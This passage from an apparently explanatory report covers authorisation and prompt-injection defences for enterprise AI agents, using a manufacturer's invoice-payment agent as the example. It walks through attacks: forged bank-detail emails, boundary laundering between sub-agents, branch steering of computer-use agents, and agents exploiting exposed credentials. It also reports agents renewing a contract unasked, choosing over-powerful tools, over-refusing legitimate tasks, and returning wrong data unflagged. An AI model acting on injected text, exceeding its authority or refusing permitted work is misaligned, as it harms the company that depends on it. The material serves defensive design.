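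The protocol recommends, but does not require, short token lifetimes, narrow permissions and a procedure for agents that need more access halfway through a task. In this procedure, the server refuses the call and identifies the missing permission, and the agent's side requests a new token. The protocol advises including the agent's earlier permissions in that request so that they aren't lost. This avoids repeated requests, but permissions can accumulate over a session. An accounts-payable agent that needed to correct one delivery record in the morning could still have that power in the afternoon. A company can prevent this by starting a new session for each task.

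WorkOS (2026), which sells login software to developers, writes that many implementations still don't follow two of the mandatory rules: the agent must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must check that the token was issued for it. WorkOS gives no count, but a buyer can check whether the agent's token requests name the server, and can send the server a token meant for another system to see if it refuses.

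Under the standard procedure, each employee approves each connection, and InfoQ (2026) reports that companies found the repeated prompts a major nuisance. An optional extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, so employees inherit access to the servers their organisation has approved. It relies on a draft internet standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which uses token exchange to turn a company login into access to an outside service. The extension is off by default, and the Model Context Protocol site notes that support varies among products.

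This gives administrators one place to approve or withdraw a server. But the Agentic AI Foundation explains that access follows an employee's existing roles and groups. A finance clerk's role covers far more than today's invoices, so the company still has to decide whether to allow each call.

### The rule for a single call

An authorisation check outside the model should allow a tool call only if the call meets four conditions at once. It must lie within the rights of the person for whom the agent acts, within the agent's own ceiling, within the scope of the present task, and within current company policy. In set notation, the check allows a call *c* only if

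*c* ∈ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *P*

where *U* contains the calls the user may make, *A* those the agent may ever make, *T* those the task needs and *P* those that policy permits at this moment. The call includes all its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. Two calls to the same tool can therefore get different answers.

Each condition prevents misuse that the others would allow. The user's rights stop the warehouse worker from obtaining bank details through the agent. The ceiling stops the finance director's agent from inheriting her power to release payments when she starts the run. Task scope stops an agent handling one supplier's invoice from accessing another supplier's file. Current policy accounts for changes since the task began, such as a freeze on a supplier under investigation. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding at each tool call because that is when identity, intent, permission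 and policy come together.

Suppose the agent has matched invoice 7731 from supplier 1042 to purchase order 5518. It requests a draft payment of €8,400, due on 30 November, to the supplier's account ending in 3391. In a second case, the invoice email contains the false notice of a new bank account, and the agent requests the same payment to an account ending in 9027. The tool, token, supplier, order, amount and date are the same in both requests.

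| Condition | Account ending in 3391 | Account ending in 9027 |
|---|---|---|
| User's rights: the clerk may draft payments up to €20,000, including to new payees | Met | Met |
| Agent's ceiling: it may draft payments only to the account in the supplier file | Met | Not met |
| Task scope: invoices in this morning's run, up to the value of the matching order | Met | Met |
| Current policy: no freeze on the supplier, and the invoice is still unpaid | Met | Met |
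| Decision | Allow | Refuse |

The check must read the correct account number from the supplier file, because the model's text may contain the attacker's number. The host program returns the refusal to the model as the result of its call. The model might then try to change the supplier file first, as in the original attack. That call also fails, because the agent no longer has permission to edit the file. An employee handles any genuine change of bank and telephones the supplier on a number already on record.

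The manufacturer could simplify the tool further by removing the account number from its arguments. The agent would supply only the supplier and invoice numbers, and the accounting system would look up the account. The agent could then not request the second payment. This design takes some programming, but it removes the need for a rule blocking such payments, which somebody could write wrongly.

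### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

The accounts-payable agent sends scanned invoices to a sub-agent that extracts the figures. The sub-agent needs to read one attachment, so the host program exchanges the main agent's token for one that only allows reading that attachment and expires in two minutes. The new token still names the clerk, along with both agents. If text in the scan causes the sub-agent to try to draft a payment, the accounting system rejects the request, because the token is for the document store and contains no payment permission.

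Surapani and colleagues argue that in a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes from a person to an agent and on to a sub-agent. The same four conditions apply to the sub-agent, which also cannot exceed the main agent's current permissions. In the reviewers' example of the request to summarise an inbox, the token would have carried the read-only limit, and the payment tool would have refused the finance sub-agent.

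Desai describes chains in which this does not happen. The last agent has all the authority needed to complete the transaction, and the earlier ones only pass instructions along. A request from someone with little authority can therefore end in a sensitive change. Builders may prefer this design because they have to configure only one agent's access, but the last agent cannot tell what the original requester was allowed to do.

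The exchange limits what the sub-agent can do, but the sub-agent can still make mistakes within those limits. If it misplaces a decimal point, the check will catch the error only if the resulting amount exceeds the matching order.

### NIST's project on agent identity

No finished official guide yet explains how to combine these parts. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to work this out in a laboratory with commercially available products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues planned to apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol. They also considered SCIM, which automates creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which can express detailed policies and delegation.

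In the paper, which consists largely of questions, NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie its identity to that of the person who approved the action, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The first project covers agents inside an enterprise, where the company controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it will not cover how the manufacturer should treat a supplier's agent that tries to query an invoice.

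More than 600 formal responses came in, according to the programme for a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of posts on agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

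According to NIST, stopping a confused deputy requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. The rule for a single call combines them similarly. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten of its principles. It has not yet published its practice guide, and NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

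A company that waits for the guide will accumulate agents on shared accounts. The inventory, separate identities and short-lived tokens rely on techniques that companies already use for other software, so the manufacturer can introduce them now and adjust the details later.

### Tests of enforcement outside the model

SEAgent, a system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applies such rules automatically. It assigns security labels to every agent, tool and document store, records how information and requests move between them, and compares each path with written policies. Depending on the policy, it allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. The decision follows fixed rules, so an attacker cannot change it by manipulating a second model.

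The researchers compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart but relies on an LLM to plan the task and assign its parts. They tested how much each defence reduced the system's usefulness, because a system could stop every attack by refusing every request.

| | SEAgent | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% on the attacks tested | No rate given here; the researchers demonstrated an attack through a poisoned document store |
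| Tasks completed | About as many as an agent without protection | Up to 34% fewer |
| False refusals of legitimate actions | Very low in most tests | Up to 20% in tasks that need several tools |

In tests with several agents, SEAgent raised the share of goals reached by up to 10.7% and cut the amount of text the models processed by more than 38%. Strict enforcement therefore does not have to make agents slower or less useful. A false-refusal rate of 20% in accounts payable would block one legitimate invoice in five, and the clerk would soon ask IT to loosen the rules.

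The 0% result should be treated with some caution. Ji and colleagues measured protection on two sets of tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and usefulness on two others, so their results do not show how often the same policies would hinder legitimate work in the situations where they stopped attacks. They also assumed that tools were trustworthy and that agents would exceed their authority only when an attacker prompted them, which excludes honest mistakes. They wrote their policies for a known set of tools. A manufacturer with hundreds of tools would have to label them all, and one wrong label could allow an attack that the tests did not cover.

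The experiments still support deciding permissions outside the model. In one case study, researchers attacked a simulated smart home agent whose model had been trained with SecAlign to resist injected instructions. They placed a guest's order to open the front door beside the owner's request to read messages, and the attack still had a good chance of working. A rule that the door opens only at the owner's request would have blocked the call even if the model had accepted the guest's order.

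### Old systems that grant everything or nothing

The scheme requires an accounting system that can distinguish drafting a payment from releasing it, and one supplier from another, which many older systems cannot do. Desai points out that their service accounts often have broad access because their designers built them for fixed programs. Suppose the manufacturer's accounting package has a single payments role that can draft payments, release them and edit suppliers. A narrow token would then be useless, because the package cannot enforce its limits.

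The manufacturer can put a small program in front of the package. The program holds the broad login, offers the agent only the draft-payment tool, and checks the arguments before passing them on. This narrows what the agent can do but makes the program a new target, since it can do everything the login allows. Parkinson and colleagues therefore count such tool servers among the parts of a system that might turn hostile. The network must also block the agent from reaching the package directly. If neither is feasible, the agent can work from a read-only export and leave the data entry to the clerk.

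An agent can also get around narrow permissions by finding credentials that grant wider ones. The laboratories' test agents that entered Indian companies mostly used credentials the companies had left exposed. If an old script on the same server contains the accounting password in plain text, an agent that can read files and run commands could log in to the accounting system with it, without ever presenting its own limited token. Companies therefore have to search for stored passwords before they narrow the agent's permissions, or at least at the same time.

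### Tasks whose needs emerge on the way

Least privilege is easiest to apply when someone can list the required actions in advance. Ji and colleagues define excess authority as any action outside the minimal set needed to fulfil the user's request, but concede that this set is often unknown beforehand. Matching invoices is fairly predictable, but an agent investigating a late delivery may need the order, then the carrier's messages, then a stock record that nobody expected it to need.

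Companies tend to grant too many permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. They also describe a user asking a coding assistant to summarise one project's open issues, a task that needs two read-only tools. With an older type of GitHub token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A token restricted to reading that project would be safer, but it would not let the assistant repair the project's code if the user asked for that next.

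Leaving the choice of tool to the model does not solve the problem. In research that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. This may be because their tool descriptions rarely indicate how much authority each tool involves.

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege". An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can gain more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner sets. Each temporary grant draws on a budget that refills gradually. The model is told how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return permissions it no longer needs. When the budget runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline.

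More powerful permissions have a higher price. The proposal suggests 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The price rises as the agent approaches a combination of properties that the company has forbidden, which can depend on what the agent has already read. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination already present, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ). For a combination of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The system always refuses the third.

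Step-up requests let permissions accumulate. The proposal addresses this weakness, but Parkinson and colleagues present no test results. They leave open how best to build the system and whether models would use the prices sensibly. A company can adopt the simpler parts without the prices: a small baseline, extra permissions that expire, and a fixed maximum. Frequent requests for the same extra permission would show the owner that the baseline is too narrow or that the agent's purpose has changed.

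### Harmful actions within granted rights

A duplicate invoice with a different number could meet all four conditions, because the supplier is genuine, the account is on file, the order matches and the new invoice number is unpaid. The manufacturer can catch this error by also checking how much of the purchase order remains unpaid. Other errors are harder to catch with rules. For example, a supplier might bill for ten hours of maintenance after doing six, and no database contains the true figure.

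An agent allowed to reply only to the sender of an invoice could still disclose a competitor's prices if the sender's email asked for them. The mail system would allow the reply because both the agent and the address are permitted. Rules based on what the agent has read can stop some of these leaks. Limits on spending and on the number of actions can reduce the loss from the rest.

Desai contrasts an agent with an employee, who may be technically able to do something and still recognise that it is not her job. A company can turn some of that judgement into rules about which tasks an agent may perform and which arguments it may use in tool calls, and each rule limits the damage the agent can do. But the agent needs some freedom of choice to be useful, so it can still make bad tool calls that the rules allow.

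### Permissions that become dangerous together

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second agent that registers new suppliers and updates their bank details from a web form. It cannot make payments, and the accounts-payable agent can draft payments but cannot edit bank details. Each agent would pass a review on its own, but together they have the power that the manufacturer took away from a single agent. An attacker who deceives the new agent can put a false account number in the supplier file, and the accounts-payable agent will then follow its rules and draft payments to that account.

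Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that companies should assess what an agent can bring about through others as well as what it can do itself. He also considers agents that approve access. An ordinary permission review may miss the power of an agent that cannot read the payroll but can grant other agents permission to read it.

His method draws a map of influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To decide which links deserve attention, Parisel arranges the company's resources as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1, and so on. The distance between two different resources is

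*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. For each pair of agents that share a resource, he takes the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. The company sets a threshold and keeps the links that reach it.

Suppose the supplier file belongs to purchasing and the supplier mailbox to finance, with a sensitivity factor of 1.5. The smallest unit containing both is the whole company, so *D* = 0 and the distance is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the link between the two agents appears on the map, and somebody would examine the combination. If both agents worked entirely within finance, *D* would be 1 and the distance about 0.19, so the link would not appear, although the fraud would be just as easy.

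As the example shows, and Parisel acknowledges, the distance measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, not how much harm an action would do. He illustrates the method on a model company but has not tested it in a real one. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit combined permissions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

With only a handful of agents, the manufacturer can skip the formula and use the inventory to list what each agent writes and which other agents read it. It can then follow each path to a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. Here the path runs through the supplier file. The manufacturer could break it by holding every change of bank details as a proposal until an employee has verified it with the supplier, so that the accounts-payable agent never reads an unconfirmed account number.

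## Keeping untrusted text from directing an agent's actions

The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent can no longer edit the supplier file, but it still reads suppliers' email. Each email is untrusted content, meaning text or data that someone outside the company's control could have written, and it becomes part of the input from which the model generates its next tool call. Narrow permissions limit the damage a hostile invoice can cause. A company can also design the system so that untrusted content has less influence over which calls the agent makes and what values they contain.

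### Why the weakness persists

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A company can put an invoice between markers and write above it that the following is only data, but the markers and the warning are more tokens in the same sequence. David C of the UK's NCSC therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, but can only make attacks on an LLM less likely or less harmful. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

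He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protection. It became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding LLMs to their applications in much the same way.

### What filters and training achieve

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes some defences that change the model and others that change its input. Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over anything it reads later. They can also put a filter in front of the model, often a second model that deletes or rewrites suspicious sentences. Simpler methods repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, or encode that text to make its origin more obvious.

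Models now differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases against each of five models without any outside protection. The attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5. The much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also had a low rate, 2.1%, probably because it failed at most tasks, including those set by the attacker.

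The zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that the model is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted their methods broke every leading model in a large test. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) report in *Language-Based Agent Control* that OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Models can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 legitimate tasks when no attack was present, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

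Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a defence that usually works is not a security boundary. A processor that forbids running code from a protected area of memory does so every time, whereas a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% that attackers can search for systematically. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and defenders may notice them, but email costs so little to send that attackers can try many times.

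Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. The manufacturer should still choose a resistant model and may add a filter, since both force an attacker to make more attempts, but it should not rely on them alone to prevent a false payment.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

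McKerchar explains on the website of the security company Sophos that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to collect private data and send it out.

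Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and on a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrusted inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants a false payment rather than data. A new session starts without the earlier messages. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check.

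The accounts-payable agent has all three. It reads suppliers' emails, has access to bank details and prices, and both drafts payments and sends replies. The manufacturer could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted inputs | It accepts invoices only from trusted senders | An attacker may have taken over a trusted supplier's mailbox |
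| B: sensitive access | It sees no purchase orders or supplier records | It can't match invoices |
| C: changing or sending | It recommends payments and replies, and the clerk enters them | The clerk does much of the old work again |

The clerk already releases the payments each day, which seems to meet Meta's call for supervision, but her approval would protect a payment only if she compared the account number with a reliable record. The original attack got past her because only that number was wrong.

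Splitting the work into two sessions is more promising. The first reads the email but has no access to company records, while the second has the records and the payment tool but never receives the email. This fails if the first session passes on a free-text summary, because the summary can include the attacker's instruction. Memory creates the same problem, because a note the agent made from a supplier's email is still untrusted when a later session loads it.

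David C recommends a simpler rule, which came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice and ask whether the company has paid it, so an agent reading the supplier's email should be able to do only those two things. This is stricter than Meta's rule, which lets an agent read hostile email and private records together as long as it can't act on them.

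Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. The rule also puts sending a short reply to a supplier and deleting a database in the same category, changes or communications, so a company still has to judge how serious each action is.

### A planner, a reader and labels

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One plans the work and has access to tools but sees no untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text and has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built a system called CaMeL around this division. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the morning's invoices, it would proceed as follows:

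1. The planner receives the clerk's request and a description of each tool, including the format of its results. It writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language that fetches the messages, extracts the invoice details, finds the orders and drafts the payments.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the mail tool returns a message, the interpreter stores it under a name such as `message`. The planner can refer to that name but never sees the contents.
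3. The program passes the message to the reader, which returns values in a fixed structure, such as an invoice number and a total.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's policy for that tool. The policy examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

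The first three steps protect the sequence of actions, which security researchers call the control flow. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't send anything. The planner has already written the program, which doesn't include a step to forward the mailbox.

Writing the program in advance would also prevent some mistakes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent that finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. There is no attack, and the supplier and amount may both be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. A program written before the agent saw the renewal notice would have no renewal step.

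The reader can still return a false value. If the program takes the bank account from the invoice, an attacker needs no extra step, because the planned payment will go to the wrong place. The labels and policies deal with this second problem, the data flow. Nikolaou and colleagues rank values by origin:

trusted < user < untrusted < reader's output

"Trusted" covers values that the planner wrote into the program, "user" covers the user's own input, and "untrusted" covers results from outside tools. A calculated value takes the highest rank among its inputs, and the two highest ranks count as tainted. Their rule for a payment tool is:

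**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

**AG** means "at every point on every path through the program". Whenever the program calls the payment tool, both the recipient and the amount must be untainted. An account number that the reader copied from a PDF would break the rule, even if the PDF looked convincing.

The list of permitted readers guards against leaks, such as the reply that gives a supplier a competitor's prices. The supplier is not on the list for those prices, so the mail tool's policy denies the call to send them.

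### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In separate attack tests, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

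Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. An undefended agent that opens a record and finds a reference to another can open that one too, but CaMeL's program does so only if the planner anticipated the reference. Stronger models write programs that cover more possibilities, which may explain why they lose fewer tasks.

These tests measured only the effect of separating the planner from the reader. Peters-Gill and colleagues wrote no policies because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. Nikolaou and colleagues did apply policies, in 97 simulated office tasks without attacks. Their counts imply that CaMeL completed 49 tasks, blocked 26 and failed at 22 because of a faulty plan. They used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had no undefended agent for comparison. A better planner would probably reduce the 22 failures,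 but the 26 blocked tasks are a more serious concern because all were legitimate.

### Designs from 2026

CaMeL protects one agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a main agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One sub-agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The instruction never reached the main agent's planner, but the main agent's program inserted the summary into a written request to a second sub-agent. That sub-agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the coworker.

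They call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. The planner receives the instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, while other values travel separately with their labels. This stopped all the remaining attacks in their tests and lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points, or 0.85 points with the two strongest models. The manufacturer should apply the same rule to its invoice-reading sub-agent. The main agent may send it a scan as data but must never paste a supplier's words into the sub-agent's instructions.

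CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planner's program before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. This can enforce an order of events, such as requiring a clerk to confirm a supplier before a payment. The system could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies fully in advance. Others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

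Zhou and colleagues drop the requirement to plan everything first. Their system, ELBA, uses a programming language that gives every value a type and rejects any program that uses a value of the wrong type. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and the function that writes to the file accepts only records of type `Trusted`. The agent can't create these records itself and has to fetch them from an approved database. A payment tool could likewise accept only payees from the supplier file.

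ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, and about 15% more when neither did, but the comparison covered only 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat. Zhou and colleagues then tested a worst case by altering the system so that its sub-agents received planted instructions as their actual task. Without policies, 16–42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed during the attacks fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. A company can therefore block the actions its policies forbid even if its model sometimes obeys an attacker, but it loses a good deal of useful work.

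Other researchers are trying to recover some of that work. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a system called Prudentia plans around the policies and treats permission to trust a piece of data separately from approval of an action. Another system, APPA, continues a blocked task in an isolated branch.

### The redesigned invoice run

The manufacturer can adopt the main ideas without installing any of these systems. Ordinary invoices go through the same steps every day, so the company's programmers can write the plan once and review it. The company then needs a planner only for unusual requests, such as holding back all invoices for one building site.

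The reader handles each invoice in a separate session, without tools, and fills in a form with three fields: invoice number, order number and total. Ordinary software rejects any entry in the wrong format, so a sentence can't pass through a field that accepts four digits. The form has no field for a bank account. The accounting system finds the order, checks that it belongs to the sender's company and compares the total with the unpaid value of the goods received. If the amounts match, the program requests a draft payment; otherwise, the invoice goes to the clerk.

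| Part of the payment | Source | What the email can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | The email, through the reader | The number itself, within a fixed format |
| Payee | The purchase order | Which of the sender's open orders the system looks up |
| Amount | The order and the delivery record | Whether the payment goes ahead, since the totals must match |
| Bank account | The supplier file | Nothing beyond the choice of order |

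A strict labelling system would still block this payment. The account number comes from the supplier file, but an untrusted order number determined which record the system opened, so the account number is also treated as untrusted. The manufacturer has to write an exception for this lookup and justify it. It can do so here because an attacker who forges a supplier's address and guesses an open order could cause a payment to the genuine supplier before the real invoice arrives, which would inconvenience the accounts department but gain the attacker nothing.

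An employee still handles genuine changes of bank and telephones the supplier. The form could include a yes-or-no box for whether a message mentions new bank details, and a "yes" would prompt that call. A false message could then cause, at most, an unnecessary call. For routine replies, the program can fill in a fixed template with the invoice number and status, so the model writes no text that could contain another supplier's prices.

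### Tasks that separation handles badly

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarises both. An agent also learns how to use a new tool from documentation that outsiders may have written. Whether such guidance is helpful or hostile depends on who wrote it and how far it changes the task, and a model often can't tell who the author is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that digital signatures could help, for instance by letting an agent rely more on signed documentation. Few suppliers sign their emails in a form that an agent could verify, so the manufacturer should have the clerk deal with any invoice that arrives with unusual handling instructions.

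Agents that operate a screen are harder to control, because the same mouse click might open a menu or release a payment. The manufacturer would face this problem if it had an agent collect invoices from suppliers' websites. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the planner-and-reader design by having the planner write many branches before the agent reads the screen. An attacker can't add a branch but can use a fake button to make the agent choose a dangerous one, which researchers call branch steering. COBRA, a defence described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), checks the web requests that clicks trigger. It does not yet have a way to judge free-form text inside a permitted request, or to recover when a page looks different from what the planner expected.

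Untrusted text can mislead an agent with false facts, even if it contains no instructions. Suppose the delivery record for an order is missing, and the program pays if the supplier confirms delivery. A dishonest supplier can trigger the payment by writing that the goods arrived last Tuesday, even though the planner never sees the email and the bank account is correct. The manufacturer can prevent this by basing the decision on its own warehouse record. It can't do this when it has no record of its own, as with the overstated maintenance hours.

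The reader can also make mistakes with a document that contains no attack. In the industrial tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw sub-agents return data for a different machine or period when they couldn't find what the main agent had requested. The main agent's program, written in advance, sometimes continued as if nothing were wrong. In accounts payable, checking that the returned order number matches the requested one would catch the equivalent error, but only if someone had thought to add that check.

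### The labour of writing policies

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right policy for an agent depends on a request that a user may have written a minute earlier. If software infers the policy from everything the agent has read, an attacker's text may influence the policy too.

CaMeL takes a lot of work to set up, even for small simulated workplaces. The four used to test it needed 28 policies for tools that change something and rules for labelling the output of 46 other tools. Programmers also had to document the format of every tool's results, because the planner writes its program before seeing any. A real company would have more work to do, because it has more tools and its suppliers change them.

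Another difficulty with labels is "label creep", in which restrictions accumulate as data moves through a system until the agents can do little with it (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*). For example, a summary of the morning's invoices would carry every supplier's restrictions, so the agent could not send it to any of them. Processing each supplier's invoices separately would keep their labels apart. In simulations, Gregory and colleagues found that the size of a system and the distribution of tools among its agents strongly affect how much label creep limits the agents. Somebody must still decide when it is safe to remove a label, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for this as an open problem. It also reports that existing tracking methods slow agents down considerably.

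The manufacturer can start with the tools that draft payments and send email rather than label everything at once. It can write policies for the few arguments that determine where money or data goes, and refer blocked calls to an employee. Zhou and colleagues consider strict policies practical in this arrangement because people have to approve only the actions that the policies can't clear.

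## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Strict policies leave some actions for an employee to approve, and every approval takes time. A company that asks too rarely may lose money it can't recover, but asking too often teaches staff to click "yes" without checking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that classified its own actions would rely on the same text that may have deceived it.

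### Four groups of actions

The manufacturer can put every action of its accounts-payable agent into one of four groups:

- Allowed: the agent acts alone.
- Allowed within limits: the agent acts alone until it reaches a fixed number, such as an amount of money.
- Approved first: the action waits at an approval gate until a person allows it.
- Forbidden: the authorisation check always refuses.

Impact is the largest loss a single action could cause, including any later loss it makes possible. Reversibility depends on whether the company can restore the earlier state, how quickly and at what cost. Likelihood is how often the agent gets the action wrong in ordinary work.

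Impact and reversibility should determine which group an action belongs to, though likelihood can move a borderline action into a stricter group. Multiplying likelihood by impact is a sensible way to rank honest mistakes, but an attacker looks for the cases in which the agent fails. An agent that misreads only one bank account in 10,000 might still accept the first forged notice it receives.

Suppose the manufacturer receives 60 invoices each working day. Forty of them are for less than €1,000, and those average €300. The finance department would like the payment program to release these smaller payments without the clerk's approval.

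| Action | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Likelihood of error | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or delivery record | Low if the data stays inside the system | Nothing to undo | Low | Allowed |
| Hold an invoice for the clerk | A late payment | Yes | Moderate | Allowed |
| Draft a payment to the account on file | None until release | Yes | Low | Allowed within limits: the unpaid value of the order |
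| Send a status reply from a template | A confused supplier | No | Low | Allowed within limits: one per invoice |
| Release a matched payment up to €1,000 | Up to €1,000 each | Only before the money leaves | Low | Allowed within limits, once the record supports it |
| Release a larger or unmatched payment | Possibly a very large loss | Rarely | Moderate | Approved first |
| Send a supplier free text | Leaked prices or an unwanted promise | No | High | Approved first |
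| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Not after payment | High, because fraudsters try it | Forbidden; an employee does it |
| Delete logs or widen its own permissions | Hidden or unlimited damage | Often not | Irrelevant, since the task never needs it | Forbidden |

Releasing €900 and releasing €9,000 belong in different groups, even though both actions use the same tool. Any action missing from the table should be forbidden until the agent's owner classifies it.

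The joint guidance is stricter than this table. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would exclude payments. The manufacturer can argue that a small, capped payment is low-risk, but only if the cap works and the manufacturer can afford to lose the capped amount.

The list of actions that need a person's approval can probably be short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that sends emails and payments would have a larger share of irreversible actions.

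### Finding unsafe cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A table of actions omits harm that comes from inaction or bad timing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for problems in how the parts of a system interact. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method for safety engineering. For the invoice run, it has four steps:

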